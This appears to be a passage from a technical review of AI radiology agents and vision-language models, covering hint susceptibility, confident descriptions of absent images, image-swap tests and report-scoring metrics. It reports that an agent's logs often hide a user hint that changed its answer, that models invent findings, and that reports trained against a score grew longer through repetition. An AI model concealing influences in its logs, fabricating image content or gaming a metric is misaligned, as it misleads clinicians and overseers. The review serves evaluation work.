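The trained agent typically gets a draft from CT-Chat, runs the classifier and then asks CT-Chat a series of questions, so the model that wrote the draft also does most of the checking. If CT-Chat misses a nodule in the draft, it may well miss it again when asked, and the agent would treat the two results as agreement. The classifier is a separate program, but it comes from the same research project as CT-Chat.

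The main comparison was with the reports CT-Chat writes alone. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 18 findings, rose by 5.8 points, or 35.4%. Micro-F1, which pools all findings and so gives more weight to common ones, rose by 5.1 points, or 18.6%. These figures imply that macro-F1 rose from about 16 to 22 out of 100, and micro-F1 from about 27 to 33. If a system missed findings and raised false alarms equally often, a micro-F1 of 33 would mean that two thirds of its reported findings were wrong and it missed two thirds of the real ones. A text classifier extracted the findings from both sets of reports, so some of these errors may be the classifier's. The reports are still too inaccurate to use without a radiologist.

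The tools helped even before training. An untrained agent with the same tools and prompt as the trained one had a higher macro-F1 than CT-Chat. On scans from another hospital, however, the untrained agent's micro-F1 was lower than CT-Chat's, and only the trained agent's was higher.

#### The hint experiment

The researchers also tested whether a suggestion in the request could change the report. For each of 1,000 scans, they picked one finding and added a correct hint about it to one request and a wrong hint to another. If a scan showed no arterial wall calcification, for example, the wrong hint might be "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification."

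After a wrong hint, RadAgent still answered correctly in 83.7% of the cases it had gotten right without a hint, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat. One likely reason is that RadAgent writes its own questions to the tools, so the user's hint may never reach them. When CT-Chat is used alone, it receives the hint together with the scan.

When a hint, correct or wrong, had changed the answer to match it, they then checked whether the output acknowledged the hint. RadAgent acknowledged it in 37.0% of these cases and CT-Chat in none. The comparison favours RadAgent because CT-Chat produces only a report, while RadAgent also produces a log in which it can mention the hint. The researchers treat 37.0% as an upper limit because the language model that labelled the acknowledgements made some mistakes. In at least 63% of RadAgent's cases, a doctor reading the log would find no mention of the hint that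 changed the answer, even though the list of tool calls could look complete.

### MedRAX and ChestAgentBench

MedRAX does not train its agent. Its reference version uses GPT-4o, and developers can add a tool by describing its inputs and outputs.

Fallahpour and colleagues also built ChestAgentBench, which has 2,500 six-option questions based on 675 published cases. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the case descriptions, and the team removed flawed ones. MedRAX answered 63.1% correctly, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o alone and 57.9% for Llama 3.2 90B, a general open-weight VLM. Choosing correctly among six options is weaker evidence than writing a correct report, because the question already suggests what to look for. The questions also include some of the patient's history, which can help a model eliminate options without the image.

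Tools did not help with every kind of question. On 380 questions from another benchmark that asked models to tell similar findings apart, MedRAX scored 52.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. On SLAKE, a set of simpler questions about medical images, GPT-4o scored 85.4% alone and 82.9% as part of MedRAX. Fallahpour and colleagues found that MedRAX sometimes struggles when its tools contradict each other.

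By October 2026, X-Ragent had raised the best published result on ChestAgentBench to 71.7% with a much smaller model of 8 billion parameters. Most of the gain over its base model came from training. The base model scored 55.1%, the trained model scored 67.4% without tools, and tools added the last 4.3 points. This suggests that a developer should test how well a better model does alone before building a large set of tools around a weak one.

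### Fixed sequences or free choice

Software with a fixed sequence runs the same tools in the same order every time, so developers can test that sequence on past patients and know that it will run the same way on the next one. The RadAgent paper suggests turning a learned sequence into a fixed one because regulators may require stable behaviour. A fixed sequence would also save computing power, because developers could switch off the tools that the agent rarely uses. RadAgent currently spreads its tools and language model over eight graphics processors.

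*RadAgents* (Zhang, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a different system with a similar name, provides some evidence that writing out the sequence of steps helps. It divides a chest X-ray among five agents, which cover airway, breathing, circulation, diaphragm and everything else. For common findings, the prompts prescribe the steps that a radiologist would follow. Without its extra step of looking up similar past cases, RadAgents reached a macro-F1 of 0.44 on report writing, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o with a free choice of tools and 0.22 for GPT-4o without tools. RadAgents also has extra measuring functions and a model that checks tool outputs, so the written steps may account for only part of the gain.

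Letting the agent choose has advantages when patients or questions differ. MammoSeek did better when the agent decided where to zoom. X-Ragent used optional tools on 64.9% of the questions its base model got wrong and 43.6% of those it got right, so it tended to use them where they were more useful. An agent can also respond when a tool fails, as RadAgent did with the question about devices, while a fixed sequence needs a programmed alternative.

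Letting the language model choose which results to request works better than giving it every result at once. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash every result, it answered every question correctly in 65.8% of conversations, compared with 90.5% when the agent requested only the measurements it needed. But choosing well requires a capable model. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right diagnostic task 99.8% of the time, while the smaller Qwen3-8B did so 86.3% of the time. Models have less trouble executing the call, and all ten that Maksudov and colleagues tested in their radiology viewer scored at least 89% on that step.

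The best design at present probably has ordinary code run the steps that every case needs and lets the agent choose which regions to enlarge and which further questions to ask. The code should check the view, compare each measurement with its limit, and confirm that the agent has covered every part of the checklist. At least one tool that checks a draft should be a different model from the one that wrote it.

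## Testing whether a description depends on the image

A report generator that ignores the image can still write "Heart size is normal" and usually be right, because most hearts are of normal size. You can't tell from the description alone whether the generator used the image, but you often can by changing the image and checking whether the description changes with it.

### How a model can answer without looking

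A VLM learns to answer questions about images by predicting the correct answers to a large set of examples. Training penalises it according to how unlikely it had judged each correct answer to be. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, prove that the best model that ignores the images can come very close to the best model that uses them. The gap between their average penalties is

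```
I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)
```

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image.

Suppose a training set contains the question "Is there a pneumothorax?" 1,000 times, and the answer is "no" 950 times. A model that ignores the picture and always gives "no" a probability of 95% has an average penalty of 0.29 bits, while a model that reads every picture perfectly has none. Learning to recognise air around the lung therefore reduces the penalty by at most 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. The language part of a VLM is also trained extensively before it receives its first image, so answering from the wording of the question is easier than learning to read the picture.

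Ordinary training sets contain no blank or mismatched images, so models don't learn how to handle them. Ahmed and colleagues propose that a model given one fills in the image that the question makes most likely and answers about that image instead. The proof applies to ideal models, and this behavior is an assumption, but it is consistent with what happens when researchers remove the images.

### Describing images that do not exist

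*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "mirage" for a confident description of a missing image. A hallucinated finding, by contrast, is an error about an image the model did receive.

The researchers, from Stanford University, wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them without any images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The test, called Phantom-0, included questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 also judged the responses, counting a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models confidently described images more than 60% of the time.

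Asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 returned a report with findings and an impression of no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro, asked about an MRI, diagnosed a large stroke in the left half of the brain. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

When the prompt included the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages, or descriptions of images they had not been given, 90% to 100% of the time. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rate sharply. Models reported missing images more often on their chat websites than through the programming interfaces that agents use, but the attachment line removed most of that difference.

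To measure which diseases the models invent, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked for a description and a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including chest X-rays and brain MRIs. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common outcomes, but more responses named a disease than gave these two combined. Heart attacks and melanoma, a skin cancer, were among the most frequent diseases. The test covered one model and used a misleading prompt, so the exact mix may not carry over to other systems.

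If the upload failed in the example of the woman with two files, the vision tool would receive only the question "Is there fluid around the lungs?" It could still return a finding of a small left effusion. The agent would compare this with the March report and tell her the fluid is still there, and its log would look normal.

### Benchmarks that text can solve

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six published benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, and the medical ones were at the upper end.

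These percentages include lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiological images, so random guessing gets about half of them right. A model that scores 70% with images would therefore keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing. The share also varies between models. On the three benchmarks for which the paper gives counts, GPT-5.1 kept 63% to 71% of its accuracy and Gemini 3 Pro kept 47% to 55%.

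The results of a further experiment are harder to explain by luck. The team trained Qwen2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On the benchmark's private test questions, it outscored all the large multimodal models and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that resembled those of a model with access to the X-rays.

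This result shows that the benchmark's questions and answer options contain clues to the right answer. The researchers do not list the clues, but one could be an option worded more precisely than the others. A developer who compared tools by their ReXVQA scores could choose the one that best exploits these clues. Little can be concluded from the result about radiologists, who had no chance to study 100,000 of the questions first.

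#### Guess mode and mirage mode

The usual check for such clues is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues call this guess mode and compared it with mirage mode, in which the model gets the same question without being told the image is missing. GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects, scores were higher in mirage mode for 23 subjects, higher in guess mode for 5, and tied for 2.

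The researchers infer that the model works in two ways. When told the image is missing, as in guess mode, it reasons cautiously from the facts in the question. When it behaves as if it had the image, it also draws on patterns learned from similar questions, such as which answers usually go with which wording. If so, filtering benchmark questions with guess mode leaves in many that a model can answer without the image. However, the researchers did not examine the model's internal workings, and the two prompts also differed in that only the guess-mode prompt asked for a written reason.

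Their remedy, B-Clean, runs every candidate model in mirage mode and deletes each question that any of them answers correctly. This removed about three quarters of the questions from three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Part of that drop comes from the filter, which also deletes questions that a model guessed correctly without the image but could have answered with it. The researchers recommend the cleaned test only for ranking the models they used to clean it. Cleaning changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks.

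A separate group stress-tested GPT-5, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models in a study that Nature Medicine published in June 2026. According to a post by Topol (2026), a cardiologist involved in the work, the models showed faulty reasoning, inappropriate shortcuts and hallucinations.

#### Two possible mechanisms

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest that mirages come in two types. In one, the model answers from language patterns without forming an internal image, and in the other, it builds a false internal image and answers as if it were real. The researchers reworded questions slightly, ran them with and without the input image, and labelled an answer mirage-like if it was nearly the same both times. They then trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open models during the runs with the image.

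When the classifier could compare paired answers to near-identical questions, it separated mirage-like answers from grounded ones 96% to 97% of the time on VQA-RAD. On MedXpertQA, whose longer questions contain more clues, it did so 71% to 76% of the time. To explain the difference, Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesise that short radiology questions push a model towards the false image, which removing clues from the text would not prevent. Their labels are uncertain because a model that uses the image may by chance give the same answer without it.

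### Swapping the patient and masking the finding

Removing the image shows only how a model answers without one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept the question fixed and replaced the patient's radiograph with another patient's. The new radiograph had the same correct answer in one version of the test and the opposite answer in the other. A model that reads images perfectly would keep all its answers in the first version and change all of them in the second.

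The evaluation covered eight open-weight systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether a finding was present. The last column of the table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on the questions that require the image. A system that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| System | Correct answers changed, same-answer radiograph | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer radiograph | Balanced accuracy |
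|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier without language | 17.7% | 59.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 63.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 61.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | 0% | 0% | 53.0% |

LLaVA-Med, a version of which MedRAX uses as a tool, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed, so its changes had little to do with the finding. The top four systems do use the image, but they left about half of their correct answers unchanged when the radiograph showed the opposite finding.

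Ordinary accuracy did not show these differences. Across all questions, the text-only MedGemma scored 55.3%, more than LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%), which both received the radiographs. On a subset in which every finding was present, the text-only MedGemma scored 91.8% and beat Gemma 4, because it answers "yes" to almost everything.

Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced every radiograph with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The three VLMs that use images answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy equalled the share of questions whose correct answer was "no". Gemma 4 often declined, in many cases because the picture showed no chest. With no image at all, Gemma 4 declined every question about a finding, while Qwen3-VL continued to answer and kept 64% of its correct answers. The drop in accuracy without the image therefore depends partly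 on a model's default answer.

Swapping radiographs is also an imperfect test, because the two images differ in more than the finding. Sicker patients more often have tubes and wires, and a model may be responding to those.

#### Covering the diseased region

Radiologists had drawn a box around the finding on each of 452 radiographs. When the researchers blacked out the box, most correct answers stayed the same, but 33.5% changed for MedGemma 1.5, 29.8% for Gemma 4 and 17.5% for Qwen3-VL. A black rectangle of the same size in a far corner changed 5.6%, 3.0% and 9.8%, so the location mattered.

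The researchers gave two radiologists the same masking test on 100 radiographs with a finding. One changed 38.4% of the correct answers and the other 13.3%, and the rates for the three VLMs that use the image fell between these. A person can often infer a finding from what remains visible, for example when fluid is present on both sides and the box covers only one. The boxes were also imprecise: in a sample of 120, one radiologist judged 58 accurate and another judged 47 accurate. An unchanged answer under a mask is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the image, and the swap is the better test.

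High stated confidence doesn't indicate that a model's answer depends on the image. All the systems that use the image were, on average, less confident in the correct answers that depended on the marked region than in those that did not. Gemma 4 averaged 97.9% confidence in the answers that depended on the region and 99.7% in the others, and Qwen3-VL averaged 82.3% and 93.5%.

#### Comparison with radiologists

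Two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on 200 questions, half about radiographs with the finding and half about radiographs without it. The eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The VLMs that use the image found about as many abnormalities as the radiologists, but they also answered "yes" for 40% to 49% of the radiographs without the finding.

A second set of 80 cases gave the opposite impression because all of them had the finding. Three radiologists scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "yes" every time. A test needs enough normal images to support a claim that a model beats radiologists.

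The systems in this study are open models, some of them small, and most are weaker than the best commercial ones.

### Radiology board examinations

Japan's examination for radiology specialists is a useful test for commercial models because nearly all of its questions include images and only members of the Japan Radiological Society can download them. Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, gave 233 questions to eight models available in spring 2025, with and without the images. The images significantly improved the scores of only two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 59% to 70%) and GPT-4.5 (from 59% to 67%). OpenAI's o3 had the highest score with the images, 72%, but scored 67% from the text alone.

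In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 327 questions and models from November 2025.

| Model | Text only | With images | Gain | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 85.3% | 11.0 points | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.3% | 76.8% | 6.4 points | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.6% | 74.6% | 3.1 points | No |

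The text-only prompt in both studies told the model it would receive no images, so these are guess-mode scores. If Asadi and colleagues are right, text-only scores would be higher in mirage mode and the gains would be smaller.

The researchers also ran an image swap, which avoids this problem. They paired each of the 94 questions from 2025 with the images from another question. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83 correctly with the right images, 72 with none and 65 with the wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75, 76 and 71, and GPT-5.1 scored 75, 73 and 69. All three models did worse with the wrong images than with none, so the images influence their answers. But Gemini 3 Pro got 69% of the questions right with the wrong images, which shows how much a model can infer from the text of an examination question.

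On the same 94 questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% and five newly qualified radiologists scored 65% to 83%. The radiologists reconstructed their answers three months after the examination, partly from memory. Examination questions also come with images that someone has already selected.

Wu (2026) also provides evidence that current models benefit from images. The study tested 10 models on clinical histories with and without key images that radiologists had picked. The images improved every model's score, by 20% to 139%, but every model still averaged below 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3.

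### Running the test on a tool

A developer can run the same tests on any vision tool. The prompt must exactly match the one the agent sends, including any automatic line about attachments, and should not reveal that the image is missing or wrong.

| Image sent | What a tool that uses the image should do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The right one, sent twice | Give the same findings both times | Findings that come and go |
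| None | Report that there is no image | Any description |
| A blank one | Report that it is blank | Any finding, or "normal" |
| Another patient's, same correct answer | Keep the answer but change details such as size and devices | The same description almost word for word |
| Another patient's, opposite answer | Change the answer | The same answer |

The first row is necessary because models' answers vary from run to run. Across five runs, Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answer every time to only 85% of the 2025 Japanese questions with images.

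The tool from the first section, which has a sensitivity of 80% for effusions and a specificity of 90%, should correctly classify 80 of 100 radiographs with an effusion and 90 of 100 without, or 170 in all. Replacing those 170 radiographs with ones that have the opposite correct answer should change about 144 of the tool's answers, or 85%. Replacing them with radiographs that have the same correct answer should change about 25, or 15%, because the tool will misread some of the new radiographs. The difference is 70 points, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 100. A tool that ignores the image has a difference of zero, whatever its usual answer. Gemma 4's difference was about 31 points.

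The developer should calculate the difference separately for each finding. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, the four systems that use images changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) when the radiograph showed the opposite. Three of them changed only 2% to 6% on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). The test cases should come from the hospital's own unpublished images, because a model may have learned the patterns of a public benchmark.

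Checking a free-text description also requires knowing what the image showed. If a tool receives the wrong patient's radiograph and describes it accurately, it is using the image, but a checker that has only the text would miss this. Ahmed and colleagues gave their automatic judge a caption of the image the model had received. The judge caught 96% of the mirages that people had identified, but only 60% of the responses it flagged were real mirages, so a person should read the flagged responses.

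### Catching mirages while the system runs

Some of these checks can run on every request. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a VLM that answered "pituitary gland" to a question about a large dark mass on a scan, whether it was given the right image, an unrelated one or a blank one. The proposed detector combines several signals. Ordinary code recognises a blank image because all its pixels have the same value, and another measure estimates how well the image fits the question. The detector also uses the VLM's own judgment of whether the image is relevant, but this is not enough on its own, because the VLM wrongly classed the unrelated image as relevant. Withholding the 30% of answers with the lowest confidence removed more than half of the mirages that still got through.

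Asadi and colleagues suggest that the agent compare a tool's answer with the answer to the same question without the image. They report that a system for heart images built this way had no mirages and kept its diagnostic accuracy. The comparison requires extra model calls for every question. A correct "no effusion" will often match the answer without the image, so a match should lead to a closer check rather than automatic rejection.

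### Teaching a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues also developed a training method that aims to remove the problem from the model itself. They first train the part that connects the image to the language model, so that it can tell the right image for a question from wrong ones. Then they train the language model on each question four times, with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and the correct response to the last three is to decline.

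The experiments covered 10 open models, some of them several times, with questions about images from ten fields, including chest X-rays. The models gave mirages for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images before training, and for 3% to 18% afterwards. The table shows averages over four training runs of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages on blank images | 73.9% | 0.4% |
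| Mirages on wrong images of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages on wrong images of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Refusals of the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row shows that the trained model refuses more good images. If a clinic sent it 200 good radiographs a day, it would refuse about 30 instead of 5. The rate varied from 3.5% to 25.0% between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the runs with the fewest mirages refused the most good images. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44% of them. Developers can make a trained model refuse less often by adjusting a single number, but mirages then increase. In one run, this adjustment cut refusals from 29% to 10% and raised mirages from 6% to 10%.

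Simpler methods worked less well. An instruction to decline when the image doesn't support the question cut mirages to 7%, but the model then refused 38% of the good images. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image left mirages at 77%. Ordinary further training on good images alone raised mirages from 45% to 96%. A hospital that adapts a VLM to its own radiographs could cause the same problem, so it should repeat the tests above after every round of training.

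Blurring good images also made a trained model refuse more of them, up to 75%. Refusing may be the right response to an unreadable image, but it would affect patients who send phone photographs.

Wrong images of the same kind remain the main unsolved problem, and they caused the most mirages on chest radiographs, which look alike. Training can only partly solve this, because the wrong image can still fit the question. If the agent asks "Is there fluid around the lungs?" and the software attaches another patient's chest radiograph, the tool can describe the image accurately, without producing a mirage, and still give an answer about the wrong person. Ordinary code can prevent this by comparing the patient identifier in the DICOM header with the one in the request before it calls the tool. A phone photograph has no such header, so the agent should show the picture to the user and ask whether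 it is the right one.

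## Counting the errors in a description

A description can depend on the image and still be wrong. To count its errors, developers usually compare it with the report a radiologist wrote about the same image. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, divide the comparison into three steps, which a person or a program can follow:

1. Split both texts into single findings. "Moderate effusions and a large heart" contains two. Normal statements such as "no pneumothorax" are findings too.
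2. Pair the findings that concern the same structure and the same abnormality, even if they disagree. "Small left effusion" and "small right effusion" form a pair, so a swapped side counts as one error instead of an omission plus a hallucinated finding.
3. Grade each difference by whether it would change the patient's care.

A finding counts as an omission if it appears only in the radiologist's report, and as a hallucinated finding if it appears only in the description. A real finding that the radiologist left out of the report therefore counts as hallucinated if the description includes it.

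Radiologists vary in how many normal findings they mention, so Corbière and colleagues don't count a missing one as an error unless it answers the doctor's question. If the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lungs, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical omission.

### Types of error

| Error | Radiologist's report | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated finding | "No pneumothorax." | "Small left pneumothorax." |
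| Omission | "Nodule in the right upper lobe." | No mention of a nodule |
| Wrong side or place | "Small left effusion." | "Small right effusion." |
| Wrong severity | "Large left effusion." | "Small left effusion." |
| False comparison | "Small left effusion." | "Small left effusion, unchanged." |

*GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds a sixth type of error, which is leaving out a change the radiologist noted. Other schemes also count errors of certainty, such as writing "pneumonia" where the radiologist wrote "possible pneumonia".

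A statement about change over time has no basis if the tool received only one image, even if the statement happens to be true. Models write such statements because they are common in the reports used for training.

Models can also get the side of a finding wrong. In *Trustworthy Medical Imaging with Large Language Models*, Das, Sakib and Ahmed (2025) showed six chatbots a chest X-ray with moderate to large effusions on both sides. Two described the effusions correctly, one reported fluid only on the right, two only on the left, and one reported none. One image is not enough to estimate how often such errors occur.

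### One wrong word

Suppose the radiologist's report is "There is a small left apical pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." The first sentence means there is a little air around the top of the left lung. The tool writes the same report but with "right" instead of "left". Nine of the ten words match, yet a doctor who relied on the description could put a chest drain in the wrong side.

Suppose another tool writes "Small pneumothorax at the left apex without effusion." This is correct but worded differently, so a good measure should give it the higher score. The table shows the scores from four common measures, calculated by hand.

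| Measure | Wrong side, same wording | Correct, different wording |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Disease-label F1 | 1 | 1 |
| RadGraph F1 | about 0.79 | about 0.51 |
| GREEN | 0.50 | 1 |

**ROUGE-L** finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. For the wrong-side description, that sequence has nine words, which is 90% of each text. For the correct description, it has only three ("small", "left", "effusion"). That is three of the description's eight words and three of the reference's ten, which gives an F1 score of 0.33.

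**BLEU-4** counts how many of the description's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference. In the wrong-side description, 9 of the 10 single words, 7 of the 9 two-word sequences, 5 of the 8 three-word sequences and 3 of the 7 four-word sequences do. BLEU-4 multiplies these four fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.66. The correct description shares no two-word sequence with the reference, so it scores 0.

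**Disease labels** can be compared regardless of wording. The program CheXbert labels each report using a list of 14 categories, including pneumothorax and pleural effusion, and F1 measures how well the two sets of labels agree. The labels don't include the side, so both descriptions get a perfect score.

**RadGraph F1** keeps more of the content. A trained parser marks the clinical words in each report as anatomy or observations and links them, for example recording that the pneumothorax is located at the apex. The original version calculates the overlap of the marked words and of the links separately, then averages the two (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *RadEval*). In the wrong-side description, five of six marked words and three of four links match, which gives about 0.79. The correct description scores lower, partly because "apex" doesn't match "apical".

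**RadCliQ** combines BLEU, RadGraph F1, the similarity of the disease labels and BERTScore, which compares words by the numerical representations a language model gives them. It weights these four measures with a linear formula fitted to radiologists' error counts, so the result is a predicted error score and lower is better. Naming the wrong side of the body barely changes most of the four measures, so it barely changes RadCliQ.

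**GREEN** uses a language model to read both reports. The model lists the matched findings and the errors, and decides which errors are clinically significant. The score is

```
GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)
```

For the wrong-side description, the absent effusion is a match and the wrong side is a significant error, so the score is 1/2. This assumes that the language model detects the wrong side and classifies it as a significant error. The score also depends on the report's length. If both texts listed the same eight additional normal findings, the score would be 9/10 despite the same error.

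### How well the measures agree with radiologists

Researchers test a measure by checking whether it ranks reports in the same order as radiologists who counted the errors. They often use Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs of reports are in the same order in both rankings.

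Corbière and colleagues compared measures on several sets of reports, three of which are in the table. In their own measure, RadMatch, a language model carries out the three steps from the start of this section and counts the significant errors. *CRIMSON* also uses a language model and weights errors by severity.

| Measure | Chest X-ray, all errors (200 reports) | Chest X-ray, significant errors (624 reports) | Body CT, significant errors (300 reports) |
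|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Another radiologist | 0.81 | not available | 0.40 |

The first column is the easiest test, because the scored reports were written for other patients and many were wrong in obvious ways. Most measures look useful there. In the second column, three AI models wrote the reports, which is closer to how developers use these measures. Word overlap and RadGraph F1 have almost no relation to the number of significant errors in those reports. Xu and colleagues, who assembled this set, found that the disease-label score rose slightly with the number of significant errors, when it should fall.

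Even the better figures need some caution. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) points out that reports with more findings have more chances for errors, so a measure can agree with radiologists partly by detecting which patients have more complicated cases. When Corbière and colleagues compared only reports about the same image, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON on the 624 reports shrank from 0.27 to 0.10. The CT figures also need caution because the same group built that test.

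Radiologists disagree so much about which errors matter that a measure can't be expected to settle the question. On the CT reports, two radiologists agreed fairly well on the total number of errors (0.69) but much less on the number of significant ones (0.40). A language model had planted the errors in these reports, and they were all meant to be significant. Of the errors they found, the radiologists rated only 29% as significant.

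Some of the failures have simple causes:

- Synonyms. RadGraph F1 gives no credit for "the liver appears enlarged" when the reference says "hepatomegaly is present", which means the same thing, according to Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ClinFusion*.
- Length. Yuan and colleagues also found that longer, worse reports raised RadGraph F1 from 11.8 to 18.8 out of 100 on one dataset. GREEN has a similar weakness. When researchers used it as a training reward, Corbière and colleagues note, reports grew up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.
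- Short answers. A model that correctly answered "Cervical spondylosis" and another answer that read "Cannot be determined from this image" both scored 0 on BLEU, ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1, and both scored 0.819 on BERTScore, in examples from Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*.

GREEN's formula also discards useful information. Ostmeier and colleagues found that the number of errors the language model listed agreed with radiologists' counts at 0.79, compared with 0.63 for the GREEN score.

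For most developers, the best choice is a language model that lists each pair of findings and each error, plus a radiologist who checks a sample of the list. Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 examinations and confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted, but agreed with only 75 of the 100 it had called significant. Asking the same language model for just the number of significant errors worked about as well as the three steps, but it produces no list for a reviewer to check. Very small models do this task poorly, and with MedGemma 1.5 4B, agreement on the CT reports fell to 0.17.

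### Hallucinated findings and omissions

Published hallucination rates range from below 1% to above 80%, partly because researchers define hallucination differently. Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, counted an answer as a hallucination if it included a finding that was absent from the image, or got the type of scan or part of the body wrong. They gave seven models 180 images, split equally between radiographs, CT and MRI, and asked for the most likely diagnosis, once with the patient's age, sex and complaint and once without. Two radiologists checked the answers.

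Of the 2,520 answers, 74.4% contained a hallucination. The rate was lowest for Gemini 2.0, at 51.7%, and highest for Perplexity, at 82.8%. Nearly all the hallucinations were invented findings, and 4.6% of the answers got the type of scan or body part wrong. The answers listed the correct diagnosis first 17.3% of the time.

Adding the patient's details raised accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0% and lowered the hallucination rate from 81.4% to 67.4%, but the models often justified their diagnoses with the patient's symptoms instead of the image. The findings they described fitted their own diagnosis in 70.2% of answers, whether or not those findings were in the image. An agent therefore can't detect an invented finding by checking whether the description fits the diagnosis.

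The models in this study date from early 2025 or before. Newer models do better, at least on examination questions. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had radiologists read the models' reasoning on 198 questions with images. Gemini 3 Pro identified the abnormality in 88.4% of the questions and failed to identify it in the other 23.

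Report generators can't get hints from question text or answer options. Corbière and colleagues scored 23 models on public datasets and compared them with a fixed report that describes everything as normal and can be written without an image. On one set of hospital chest X-rays, the fixed report had 2.53 significant errors per patient, and the best model had 2.08. Only three of the ten chest X-ray models beat the fixed report on that set. On CT, 38 of 41 results were worse than the fixed report.

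The CT models missed at least 62% of the significant findings and added many that the radiologists hadn't reported. CT-Chat, which writes the first draft for the RadAgent system, reported atelectasis in 57% of the scans where the radiologist reported it and in 49% of those where the radiologist didn't. Another model, Merlin, reported a removed uterus in 86% of the patients whose radiologist had described a prostate.

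Some of the extra findings may be real. But on two of the CT datasets, between 43% and 69% of them would have to be real or harmless for even the closest model to match the fixed report.

### ClinFusion

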